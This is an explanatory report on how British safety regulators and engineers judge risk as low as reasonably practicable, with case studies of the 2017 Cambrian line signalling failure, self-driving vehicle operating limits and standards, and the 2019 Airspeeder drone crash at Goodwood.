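British railway engineers used to work from *Engineering Safety Management*, known as the Yellow Book. The industry's main reference is now *Taking Safe Decisions*, from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a not-for-profit company whose members are the railway companies. RSSB first published it in 2008 and reissued it in 2014. The current edition, RSSB's *Taking Safe Decisions (2019)*, is shorter but keeps the same principles. It sets out four stages for a company to follow: identify the need for a change, decide what the change should be, make it safely, and check that the decision was right.

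RSSB gave the usual test of gross disproportion in its slides for the *RM3 Workshop* (2019), held by the railway safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). RSSB's *Taking Safe Decisions* treats HSE's three risk regions as a guide for regulators that companies may also find useful for setting priorities. One of RSSB's *Taking Safe Decisions worked examples* is about removing fire extinguishers that no longer make anyone safer, a decision based largely on qualitative analysis and expert judgement.

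Like HSE, ORR expects companies to follow good practice. *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022) tells ORR staff to challenge an industry standard if they have evidence that it doesn't control a risk well enough. A cost-benefit analysis can help but should not be a company's only argument. A company also can't reject a precaution because of its total cost across many machines. If a guard costs £5,000 and the company has 400 similar machines, it must weigh £5,000 against the risk from one machine, even though fitting guards to all of them would cost £2m.

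ORR found evidence that most companies apply the test of reasonable practicability before they adopt a safety measure, but not consistently, as Gilmartin and Sobun acknowledge on RSSB's behalf in *Sound safety decisions for a high-performing railway*. ORR recommended that the industry improve its understanding of the test, and RSSB released an online course in 2025. Few court rulings show how the test applies to railways, according to the International Railway Safety Council (2017).

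### Three ways to accept a risk

A company that wants to change the main-line railway must also follow the "common safety method" for risk assessment, which Britain kept from European law after leaving the EU. ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) sets out the steps. The company decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. For a significant change, it must analyse the hazards and appoint an independent body to assess its work. It can then accept the risk from each hazard on one or more of these grounds:

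- the design follows a code of practice that controls the hazard;
- the design compares well with a similar system, known as a reference system;
- an explicit estimate shows that the risk is acceptable.

ORR considers that a company that applies these principles correctly to every hazard, and puts suitable controls in place, should have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It also expects a court to treat such an assessment as sufficient under Britain's general safety law. So it matters a great deal that the company has chosen a principle that fits.

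Codes of practice and comparisons with a reference system suit software because neither requires anyone to know how often the software fails. A company relying on a code shows an assessor that its developers did the work the code specifies. A company using a reference system argues that the new software does the same job as the old, under the same conditions, and is no more dangerous. It doesn't matter whether the old software fails once in 10 million hours or once in 100 million, provided people have good reason to accept that software.

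Both arguments can fail when a system is novel. A code doesn't help with a hazard its writers didn't consider, and a comparison fails when no accepted system does the same job in similar conditions. A reference system that has only just entered service is weak evidence, because its own faults may not have appeared yet. When neither argument works, the company has to estimate the risk explicitly, which again means judging how likely the software is to fail. In practice, engineers usually do this by claiming an integrity level on the basis that they followed a standard, so even an explicit estimate often depends heavily on a code of practice.

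### Integrity levels for signalling software

Three European standards governed the safety of the Cambrian system during its design. EN 50126 covered safety management and integrity levels, which the railways took from IEC 61508. EN 50128, since replaced by EN 50716, covered software development, and EN 50129 covered the approval of individual systems.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) explains how EN 50128 works in its report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). Engineers turn the client's needs into system requirements, then software requirements, then a design and finally code, checking each stage against the one before. They then test the code against each stage in reverse order. This process is good at catching a programmer's misreading of a requirement but much worse at catching a missing requirement, because the checks compare the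 code with the documents.

The Cambrian line uses the European Train Control System, which does not need lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed. The driver sees the speed on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it. Under the European specification, this system may let a train exceed its safe speed or distance no more than twice in a billion hours, which requires the methods of SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. If ten trains each ran 5,000 hours a year, that limit would allow one such failure in 10,000 years. The specification made no exception for temporary speed restrictions.

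### The morning of 20 October 2017

The block centre kept permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but a restart wiped the temporary ones. A separate computer, the restriction server, then had to send them again. Signallers entered and checked restrictions on a terminal connected to this server.

Just after 23:00 on 19 October 2017, a train at Machynlleth requested a stretch of track that it had already released and the system had since given to another train. The block centre's programmers had not foreseen this conflict, but they had written the software to restart safely after any conflict. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. This time, the server did not send the temporary speed restrictions between Dovey Junction and Pwllheli. The procedure required signallers to compare the terminal's display with a printed list before releasing the block centre. The display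 showed every restriction in place, and normal running resumed at about 23:19.

Three trains ran over the line the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. Drivers were supposed to know the restrictions from weekly notices and report any that did not appear in the cab, but RAIB notes that reliance on the display may override their memory of the notices. At about 10:02, a fourth train travelled at about 80 km/h between Barmouth and Llanaber, where the limit was 30 km/h. Its driver reported the fault.

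All seven missing restrictions were meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. A train that comes into view 100 metres away takes 12 seconds to reach the crossing at 30 km/h and 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Staff restored normal working at 15:50 after deleting the server's database, entering the restrictions by hand and sending a test train through. They did not save the database or the server's event log first, so RAIB could not be certain what had started the failure.

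### One thread, two jobs

The restriction server ran several threads, parts of a program that run side by side. One of them, the "Operation thread", sent the restrictions to the block centre. It also compared what the block centre held with what the signallers had entered, and passed the result to the signallers' display. When this thread stopped, the block centre received no restrictions and the display kept showing the data from before the restart. The button for releasing the block centre also became available when it should have been inactive.

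The software had no alarm for the thread that failed. The threads on either side of it exchanged messages with the block centre and the terminal every half second, and an alarm would have sounded if either link had failed, but both kept working. An error message probably appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The flags on the signallers' display would also have reappeared all at once instead of one by one, but the procedure did not require anyone to watch them return.

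Engineers at the supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), reproduced the failure on a replica by stopping this thread. They also found that a mismatch in the server's database could stop the thread. RAIB considers a corrupted database the probable cause. The corruption would have happened after 27 September, when the previous restart reloaded the restrictions correctly. Until the next restart, the block centre would have kept sending trains the right speeds, so the fault could have gone unnoticed for up to three weeks.

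Ansaldo had built the server only to SIL 2, which its designers knew was not enough, and they relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that the server fails to reload the restrictions after 1 restart in 1,000, and that a signaller overlooks 1 wrong display in 100. With 11 restarts a year, trains would run without restrictions about once in 9,100 years. But if the fault that loses the restrictions also freezes the display, the signaller has nothing wrong to notice, and the interval falls to 91 years. The longer interval comes from multiplying the two probabilities without establishing that the failures are independent, which is the error the Sizewell B study group warned against.

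This error can also reverse an ALARP decision. Ansaldo could have reconfigured the block centre, even after it entered service, to keep temporary restrictions through a restart. It considered this unnecessary because signallers checked the display. Suppose the change would have cost £200,000, and one restriction protected a weak bridge, so that losing the restriction carried a 1 in 5 chance of killing ten people. If the signallers' check was useless, the change would be worth £880,000 over 20 years, at £2m for each death prevented, and the company would have to make it. If the check worked as the designers believed, the change would be worth £8,800. The cost would then be about 23 times the benefit, and a company using a disproportion factor of 10 could refuse.

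ORR's internal guidance suggests that companies allow for uncertainty, possibly by giving extra weight to the consequences of rare failures whose likelihood is very uncertain. In this example, tripling the consequences would bring the cost below eight times the benefit and make the change compulsory, but doubling them would not. ORR does not suggest a figure. Extra weight is also only a partial remedy, because a company has no reason to apply it to an assumption it hasn't recognised as doubtful.

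### An approval from another railway

The server's software began on a Spanish high-speed line between Madrid and Lleida. Ansaldo adapted it for the Cambrian line and for the LGV Est, a French high-speed line from the Paris area to Strasbourg. For the Cambrian safety argument, Ansaldo started from the French version and analysed how the Cambrian version differed. Its safety report, which the track owner Network Rail countersigned, stated that the French product met its safety requirements and achieved SIL 2. The report did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

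Ansaldo later changed that design for the French line, where maintenance staff enter the restrictions at a site away from the signallers. If each restart had wiped the restrictions, the signallers would have had to ask the maintenance staff to check them and release the system. Ansaldo therefore stored the restrictions in memory that survived a restart and managed them to SIL 4. The change was meant to solve an operating problem, but it also removed the weakness that later affected the Cambrian line, which kept the original design.

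EN 50129 provides for a separate safety case for a reusable product such as the restriction server. Ansaldo had not written one because its French client, the state railway SNCF, had not required it. The Cambrian project's independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, recorded the gap as an observation in its most serious category and asked for an independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo sent SNCF's review of a document about the entire French signalling system. The assessor accepted this as sufficient and closed the observation before the French system had entered service.

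Hitachi told RAIB that nobody could have written a product safety case for the server, because it used commercially available hardware and software. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case, or an equivalent, would probably have exposed the fault. It had good reason to think so, because the documents that Ansaldo used instead never identified how dependable the server had to be when it stored and reloaded restrictions after a restart, and a product safety case should have had to address that.

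Other checks also missed the fault:

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Nobody wrote down that the display needed a different data path from the upload. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain built the software |
| Hazard analysis | Ansaldo considered a wrong display but did not identify that one thread served both functions. RAIB could not establish why |
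| Testing | The relevant test did not cover a failed thread, and Ansaldo could produce no theoretical analysis of one |
| Network Rail's review | Network Rail had limited experience of the technology, and its review groups did not have the task of examining the server's requirements critically |
| European conformity assessment | The server lay outside the equipment that the European specification covered, so the assessors did not have to examine it in detail |

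### Relying on a standard and on an earlier approval

Supporters of the European standards can fairly argue that the incident counts in the standards' favour because the project went wrong by departing from them. EN 50129 already required designers to look for single points of failure, and EN 50128 required tests to show that the software met its safety requirements. Ansaldo could have prevented the failure by monitoring the thread or using separate data paths, both ordinary engineering measures.

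The assessor saw the departure, classed it as serious and then accepted a substitute. Several organisations worked through a demanding process, and each had some reason to think that another had examined the server. An assessor can more easily confirm that a hazard analysis exists than that it is complete. Any company that relies on IEC 61508 in place of a failure rate faces the same difficulty.

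Ansaldo's use of the French project was weaker still. The strength of a comparison with an accepted system depends on that system's record, and the French system had none when the Cambrian project relied on it. The two railways also made different people responsible for checking restrictions, which led Ansaldo to redesign one system but not the other. A sound comparison would have named the exact version that SNCF had reviewed and required Ansaldo to report any later changes to it.

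Operating experience on the Cambrian line would not have revealed the problem in time. The system had been in full service since March 2011, long enough for about 70 restarts at the rate seen in 2017. Even if the restrictions had reloaded correctly every time, that would establish with 95% confidence only that the reload failed no more than about once in 23 restarts. This is far too weak to support a SIL 4 claim, although six years without trouble might have seemed reassuring without the calculation.

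The industry was also collecting too little information to make good comparisons in future. Its reporting standard had included a form for failures of the European train control system since 2008, but the categories on the form were still blank in the 2016 version. RAIB found no evidence that Network Rail had a formal process for learning from reported signalling failures or for using the lessons when it bought new systems. Staff on the Cambrian line kept a more detailed record of the defects on that line.

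### What changed afterwards

Shortly after the incident, staff at Machynlleth began entering all temporary restrictions by hand after a restart and checking them with a test train. They later switched to deliberately restarting the system a second time, then using a separate data logger to confirm that the restrictions have loaded. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving them. In March 2019, Hitachi updated the software to remove the cause of the type of restart that occurred on 19 October.

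RAIB made five recommendations in December 2019. It asked Network Rail to write a mandatory procedure for its role as a client when buying safety-critical software, covering among other things how far it can rely on a system's previous acceptance. It also asked Network Rail to improve how the industry learns from software failures, and to make sure staff on the Cambrian line save the data needed to investigate them. It asked Hitachi to review its safety processes and provide a technical solution that met SIL 4, so that signallers would no longer have to verify the speed restrictions after a restart.

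Hitachi's review came first, and ORR (2020) classed it as implemented within a year. ORR (2021) did the same for the procedure on saving data. Stewart (2023), who handled RAIB's recommendations at ORR, closed the one on Network Rail's role as client. RAIB says Network Rail has reported that its actions are complete. Stewart (2024) closed the remaining two, on learning from failures and on the technical solution. "Closed" means that ORR plans no further action, so closure alone is not evidence that Hitachi installed a SIL 4 solution.

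*Taking Safe Decisions* remains in use. Gilmartin's *Is there a balance between safety and costs?* describes cost-benefit guidance that RSSB refreshed in 2025. It also describes recent uses of the framework to plan speed restrictions in bad weather and to manage medical impairment in train drivers. Neither example involves AI, but the common safety method covers any technical change to the main line, including one that uses a learned model.

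The international standards for AI in safety functions are unfinished, so a company installing a camera system that has learned to spot people on the track could not yet rely on an established code for the learned part. A comparison with the same product on another railway would be doubtful if the supplier had retrained it since, or if the other line had different lighting, scenery and trains. The company would probably have to estimate the risk explicitly. It could measure how often the camera misses a person in a fair sample of conditions, but it would also need to know whether drivers watch the track less carefully once the camera is there. If they do, it could not simply multiply the camera's miss rate by the driver's.

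## Self-driving vehicles and civil drones: limiting where they may operate

On the Docklands Light Railway in London, driverless trains run behind barriers that keep people off the track, and a signalling system controls the traffic. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with self-driving cars, which share open roads with everyone else. A drone above an airfield has no barriers either. Engineers therefore specify the conditions in which the system may operate and design it to stop or hand over control outside them. This reduces risk even when nobody knows how often the software fails. AI companies do something similar when they limit who can use a model.

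### Setting the limits

An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as place, speed, weather and traffic, in which an autonomous system is designed to operate. The domain for a small self-driving shuttle might be lit, snow-free roads with a 30 mph speed limit. Many towns would meet these conditions.

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), a report that the engineering company led for the government, proposes a second definition alongside it, the "target operating domain", which describes the actual routes or area where the vehicle will run. The design domain must cover everything in the target domain, and someone must check that the written target domain matches the real streets, because a roadside cabinet that blocks the view or an unusual junction can change how a vehicle behaves. Under this proposal, tests in Greenwich and Coventry could not justify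 approval for a route in Milton Keynes that the vehicle had never driven.

HORIBA MIRA would include every foreseeable situation that needs an immediate response within a vehicle's operating limits, even one the vehicle handles badly. A shuttle's limits can exclude heavy snow, because a shuttle that detects snow has time to stop its service. But on a university campus they must include e-scooter riders, because the shuttle has to react to them at once. If the developer could exclude e-scooters on paper, it could avoid testing for them.

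The vehicle needs to detect when it is about to go outside these limits. It might measure rainfall, compare its position with a map, or check that each sensor still works. HORIBA MIRA suggests a table of permitted combinations of conditions, manoeuvres and working equipment. For example, a shuttle with a failed side radar might be allowed to continue at walking pace but not to turn across traffic.

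The vehicle must then do something safe, such as slowing down, stopping, or handing over to a person. But a person who has not been watching the road may need many seconds to take over. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within its intended domain. Where handing over would be impracticable or unethical, their method requires the system itself to stay safe outside the domain.

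Finally, the developer widens the limits as evidence accumulates, perhaps from dry days to rain or from one district to the next. Each change alters the conditions the vehicle will meet, so the developer has to show again that the design domain covers them.

### Why restriction suits ALARP

An operator who halves the miles a shuttle drives at least halves the expected number of accidents, whatever the accident rate, provided the remaining miles are no more dangerous than those cut. Cutting the most dangerous miles first reduces expected accidents further. The main drawback is lost service, which is usually easier to estimate than a failure rate.

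Suppose a town runs ten shuttles at up to 50 km/h. On a dark, wet road their sensors reliably pick out a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. A shuttle takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. From 50 km/h it needs 26 metres to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. From 40 km/h it needs 18 metres and stops in time. A better sensor that sees 30 metres ahead would also solve the problem, without slowing the service. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

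The speed cap would cost £600,000 in lost fares over ten years, and better sensors for the fleet would cost £150,000. Without either measure, the operator expects a death between once in 20 years and once in 200 years, and it values preventing a death at £2m. The table gives each measure's cost divided by its benefit.

| Measure | Death once in 20 years | Death once in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap alone | 0.6 | 6 |
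| Sensor alone, preventing 90% of the deaths | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Cap added to a sensor that prevents 90% | 6 | 60 |
| Cap added to a sensor that prevents 99% | 60 | 600 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator cannot refuse both measures. The sensor is much better value, but its benefit depends on how often it misses someone, which nobody knows when it is fitted. The operator can drop the cap if the sensor prevents 99% of the deaths, but may have to keep it if the sensor prevents only 90%.

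The operator can therefore start with the speed cap, because its effect can be calculated from stopping distances, and test the sensor while the cap is in place. About 300 trials without a miss would support the 99% figure with 95% confidence, if the trial conditions resembled those on the town's roads on a wet night. Restriction suits ALARP because it lets operators control a risk before they have enough evidence to compare the alternatives.

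The cap still depends on the old sensor detecting the pedestrian at 20 metres. If the sensor misses someone altogether, the cap's only effect is to reduce the kinetic energy of the impact by 36%. An operator who claims that a restriction needs no reliability figures should check what else has to work for the restriction to be effective.

Restriction can also move risk elsewhere. If some passengers drive because the shuttles are slower, and they crash more often than the shuttles do, the cap could increase deaths overall. The Ministry of Defence faced the same difficulty when it grounded helicopters. Estimating the cap's net effect therefore again requires comparing the shuttle's unknown accident rate with a human driver's.

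### What miles without a crash can show

Developers often try to establish that rate by driving. Suppose, as a round figure, that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A developer can show with 95% confidence that its self-driving fleet is no worse only if the fleet drives about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take almost 14 years to drive that far.

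Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers takes many more miles. If its true death rate is 20% lower than the human one, then over 5.4 billion miles it would cause about 43 deaths where human drivers would cause 54. Chance can easily move a count of 43 up or down by ten, so a shorter distance would not reliably separate the two rates. For a long time, the distance required made it look hopeless to gather this evidence by driving before deployment, and it still does for a new developer.

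Large driverless fleets have since produced safety data. The Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, cites peer-reviewed research by the American operator Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. A separate analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

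These miles provide little evidence about deaths. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused an average of 0.57 deaths over the same distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 57% chance of causing none. Serious injuries are more common, so they provide stronger evidence, but the counts can still be small. If a fleet had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 20, the estimated reduction would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 97%.

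A fleet's safety advantage also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. If impaired, distracted and law-breaking drivers covered a tenth of all miles but had 40% of the serious crashes, everyone else would have serious crashes at two-thirds of the average rate. A fleet with 85% fewer serious crashes than average would then have 78% fewer than these better drivers, while a fleet with 30% fewer than average would be slightly worse than them. Waymo's fleet would still be safer after this adjustment, but a fleet with a smaller improvement might not be.

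The data come from one company and from American roads, and the insurance study used data that Waymo provided. The Department for Transport accepts that the results may not hold for other operators or for future services in Britain. Although they are weak evidence about any particular new vehicle in Britain, the results are good evidence that a carefully limited service can outperform ordinary drivers where it runs.

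Developers also use miles driven to justify widening the limits. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar where engineers and researchers discussed a method they had seen in industry. The developer drives a certain distance with a safety driver and no crashes, infers how safe the vehicle is, removes the safety driver, and uses further miles to extend the safety claim.

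The Bayesian rule that gives a tester with no prior view only even odds of doubling a failure-free run can also be used to judge how large a step is reasonable. After *X* miles without a crash, the chance of driving another *Y* without one is *X*/(*X* + *Y*). After a million crash-free miles, the next 100,000 have a 91% chance of being crash-free. Small steps are therefore safer, but only if the new miles resemble the old ones. Miles in a new city do not, which supports HORIBA MIRA's insistence on testing the actual route.

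The seminar found other weaknesses. Developers change the software between drives, and after a crash they may argue that it was a freak event, was someone else's fault, or would not happen with the latest version. The seminar suggested starting instead from the claims in a strong safety case and revising confidence in them as the vehicles report problems. This addresses the objection that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, but that confidence then depends more on the safety case.

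HORIBA MIRA recommends counting failures that happen to do no harm, such as failing to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. If only one undetected pedestrian in 500 steps into the vehicle's path, there are 500 times as many detection failures to count as collisions. A developer can then find a weakness long before it hurts anyone, but estimating injuries from detection failures requires further assumptions.

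### How limits fail on the road

A limit such as "no heavy rain" is useful only if everyone agrees what counts as heavy rain. The experts at the 2024 seminar called the lack of specification and consistency in operational design domains a critical issue for the industry. They also wanted a common understanding of how much risk to accept when a vehicle leaves its domain. Without consistent definitions and that common understanding, a regulator can't easily compare two developers who both claim to stay inside their limits.

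A vehicle can also leave its domain without detecting this. Fog may hide a pedestrian from a camera and also keep the camera from recognising the fog. The restriction server on the Cambrian line hid its own failure in a similar way. A separate instrument that measures visibility would be a better monitor than a second program reading the same camera. Troubitsyna and colleagues suggest that detecting when a vehicle leaves its domain might itself need machine learning, which makes the monitor's independence harder to establish.

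The monitor has one advantage over the driving software. It acts only when the vehicle reaches a limit, as a protection system does, so engineers can test a modest claim about its reliability. If a shuttle meets fog 50 times a year and its monitor misses fog 1 time in 100, the shuttle drives on in fog about once every two years. Engineers could run the 300 trials needed to support that miss rate with a fog machine and a test track.

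Some hazards arise even where a self-driving vehicle is allowed to operate. An ambulance can appear on any street in any weather, so no sensible design domain can exclude it. McDermid and colleagues list giving way to emergency services among the things the vehicle's safety concept should cover. They note that this does not always happen, citing an August 2023 *New York Times* report about a crash in San Francisco involving a driverless car run by Cruise. Tighter limits on speed or area would reduce such encounters, but the vehicle would still have to handle the rest.

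### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a different standard from ALARP for authorising self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Under the Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Ministers must judge this with particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for roads that are safer than they would otherwise be.

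The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for judging human driving. This is a higher standard than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

ALARP can require a safety measure even when a car already passes a test based on matching careful drivers. Suppose careful drivers cause one death in 200 million miles, and a self-driving car that exactly matches them covers 250,000 miles in its life. It has a 1 in 800 chance of killing someone, which amounts to £2,500 of expected harm if each death is valued at £2m. ALARP would require a £200 modification that cut this risk by a tenth, because the reduction would be worth £250.

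The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a car were slightly worse than a careful driver and every improvement cost a hundred times its benefit, its risk could still be ALARP. The car would nevertheless fail the comparison with a careful driver, because the Act's minimum applies however much improvements cost.

The government does consider cost when it decides how high to set the Act's standard. The Department for Transport rejected a standard above "careful and competent" because nobody had defined one that developers could measure, and because it would probably delay vehicles that could save lives. The Department compared costs and benefits once, for the whole country, whereas under ALARP each operator would have to compare them for each safeguard.

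An operator may have to satisfy both. HORIBA MIRA advises that any deployment should meet ALARP, whatever other method supports the safety argument. The draft principles partly match this, since under them vehicles should "seek to minimise" risk to all road users, but they do not set out how much an operator must spend to do so.

Two of the ten draft principles deal directly with limits. Vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits their makers designed them for, and should have a strategy for when they risk exceeding those limits. Their designers should also take account of the territory where they will operate. "Territory" is a much looser requirement than HORIBA MIRA's named route, so the authorisation conditions would have to supply the detail. Any comparison with human drivers has to be with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in similar places and circumstances,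 which would rule out a simple comparison with average American drivers.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, crash rates vary between kinds of road, and the results would arrive too late to inform the authorisation decision. The draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Two government agencies have adapted driving examiners' assessment framework to assess this behaviour, initially in commercial pilot schemes.

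The department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument, because a machine that passes a driving test may fail in ways no examiner would think to check, whereas a human who passes can be expected to recognise a fallen tree without being tested on it. Troubitsyna and colleagues consider a reference human driver intuitive and possibly useful for judging a vehicle after an accident, but they doubt that anyone can build a complete model of one for approving vehicles beforehand. The scheme therefore depends on the Act's requirement to monitor the fleet and report every year.

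The safety principles are not yet in force. The Department for Transport set 9 September 2026 as the deadline for consultation comments (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, expects the government to lay the statement before Parliament in 2027, and a summary of committee correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 for the full regulatory framework. A United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses the same benchmark, should take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. Future Transport-News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026) reports that a pilot programme launched in May to gather evidence from real operations.

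### The Airspeeder at Goodwood

In one civil drone case, a regulator relied on restriction because it knew that the aircraft was unreliable. The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II was a 95 kg radio-controlled aircraft with four propellers, built as a three-quarter-size version of a planned crewed racing aircraft. Its Australian makers wanted to show it to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex in July 2019. It was too heavy to fly under the ordinary rules, so they needed an exemption from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and had to submit a safety case.

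According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) report *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the CAA concluded from the documents that the aircraft had little redundancy and several single points of failure. It also concluded that the aircraft could not measure its own position, so software could not keep it inside a boundary. The CAA limited the aircraft to a marked area, a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres per second, rather than requiring better equipment. There was also a buffer zone between the flight area and the guests.

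These limits were based on a calculation of how far the aircraft would travel after a "kill switch" cut its power. At the maximum height and speed, it would fall for 2 seconds and land about 22 metres further on. The CAA wanted it to come down at least 30 metres from the viewing platform. But the calculation left out the time someone would take to notice a problem and press the switch, during which the aircraft would cover another 11 metres every second.

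The guests were 75 metres from the edge of the flight area, a 45-metre buffer plus a further 30 metres. The table shows how long the kill-switch operator had to act if the aircraft crossed that edge flying straight at the guests. The figures for the fastest speed come from the same calculation.

| Speed | Distance covered while falling | Time to keep it within the buffer | Time to keep it off the platform |
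|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s, the limit | 22 m | 2.1 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 16.7 m/s, the display speed in the safety case | 34 m | 0.7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 25 m/s, the fastest speed in the flight | 50 m | None | 1 second |

European guidance for later drone operations assumes a reaction time of 2 seconds. A person reacting that quickly could only just keep the aircraft within the buffer at the speed limit, and at the speed the pilot reached, even the platform was not safe.

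The pilot broke several limits within about a minute. He took off 85 metres from the agreed point and flew parts of two passes inside the buffer zone. The aircraft averaged 12.9 metres per second, above the limit. The safety case required a spotter 150 metres from the pilot to watch the boundary, but nobody stood there. The map of the flight area was out of date because the aerodrome had since narrowed the runway that marked its edge. The wording of the limits was unclear, and investigators had to ask the CAA whether the speed limit applied everywhere or only near people.

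About 65 seconds after take-off, the pilot lost control. The crew tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft was designed to hold its last throttle setting if it lost the radio signal, and it had just begun to climb, so it kept climbing until its battery ran down. It reached about 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, then crashed in a field 40 metres from occupied houses and about 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt, but a stronger wind could have carried it over Chichester.

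Every restriction depended on a radio link. The pilot kept the aircraft in its area by radio, and the kill switch used a second radio on a different frequency. The switch had no return signal, so nobody could tell that it had lost contact until they tried to use it. Its designers had wired it to leave the power on if it failed, so that a faulty switch would not bring down a healthy aircraft. This was the wrong compromise for a demonstration beside a crowd and a town. HORIBA MIRA recommends that a self-driving vehicle using wireless data remain safe when it loses the signal.

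The makers had considered the loss of the radio link and rated it "catastrophic" but "improbable", using a word in place of a number, which weakens many risk matrices. They based the rating on a long-range, high-power radio, a backup link, the kill switch and a check of signal strength. But UK rules limited the radio's power to a fortieth of what they had used in Australia, and on the day they set it lower still. The second transmitter was in the workshop. They had checked the signal by carrying the control box around the site while it was outside the aircraft's metal frame, and had not tested the kill switch's range.

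Other statements in the safety case were untrue. It stated that the aircraft had passed an airworthiness assessment by Australia's aviation regulator, but the regulator told investigators that the aircraft "was not subject to any specific assessment". It stated that having four motors provided redundancy, though the aircraft could not be controlled if one propeller stopped. It also listed a return-to-take-off function that the aircraft did not have.

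The safety case also claimed that risks were as low as reasonably practicable because the makers were flying the smaller prototype rather than the full-size aircraft. This misuses the test, because being safer than a very dangerous alternative does not show that nothing more could reasonably be done. The makers could have tested the kill switch at full range, fitted a switch that cut the power when it lost its signal, or flown without spectators. Each would have taken little money or effort compared with the harm from a crash into the crowd.

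The CAA could have discovered many of these problems by looking at the aircraft. Investigators found exposed wiring, poor soldering and plastic ties holding critical parts in place. But the CAA did not meet the makers or inspect the aircraft before it issued the exemption on 3 July, the day before the accident. It had asked the Australian regulator for information but went ahead without it. Two CAA staff attended the flight, but the crew turned down their request to watch the briefing because time was short. The makers also had not reported a hard landing the day before the flight, after which they moved the control box from the damaged aircraft to the one that crashed.

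Suppose an inspection would have cost £2,000 and stopped the flight, and a crash into the guests would have killed ten people. At £2m per death, the inspection would have been worth its cost if the chance of that crash was at least 1 in 10,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, it would have been reasonable at 1 in 100,000. The regulator already knew that the aircraft had several single points of failure, so it could see that an inspection was needed without a measured failure rate.

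### What the regulator changed

The investigators made 15 recommendations. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2025) rates 11 of the responses adequate, three partially adequate and one not adequate, as of January 2025. In one of the partially adequate responses, the CAA agreed to examine larger, custom-built drones and watch a test flight, but said this was impractical in some other cases. Its staff choose what to inspect according to risk, which makes sense with a limited team, but the initial estimate of risk may rest on the applicant's own documents.

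The inadequate response was to the investigators' request that the CAA review radio surveys whenever a drone's safety system relies on a radio link. The CAA only advised operators to keep records. It was firmer about design, stating in 2021 that it was unlikely to accept a safety feature that needs a radio signal to trigger it, and would look for systems that activate when the link is lost. That position is the more useful lesson, because a survey only shows what the signal was on the day it was measured.

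Drone operators now use the UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights that fall outside the low-risk "open" category but do not need the full certification required of crewed aircraft. An international group of aviation regulators developed the underlying method. SORA converts the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft into a required level of rigour. A heavy drone above a busy street would need stronger evidence about its design, operator and crew than a light one above an empty field.

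A drone operator can therefore lower the requirement by choosing a safer place to fly, just as a shuttle operator can accept a speed cap until it has tested a better sensor. The drone method closely resembles a safety integrity level, since both set the rigour of the work according to the risk to be controlled. It has the advantage that an inspector can check population and air traffic on a map without knowing how often the drone fails.

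The Airspeeder accident shows the main danger in this approach. The aircraft was meant to fly over a closed stretch of aerodrome with no one underneath, so the risk to people on the ground looked low. It came down beside a housing estate with 24,800 joules of energy, about 300 times the 80 joules above which European rules restrict flights over people. Flying in an empty area can count as lower risk only if there is good evidence that the drone will stay there even if its controls fail.

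In 2022, before SORA was ready, the CAA described its existing assessments as subjective and expected SORA to deal with minimum performance more systematically. The AAIB accepted this plan when it closed two recommendations for minimum design and safety standards, but noted that the CAA had not introduced the standards.

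## Machine-learning components: the York assurance method and its tests

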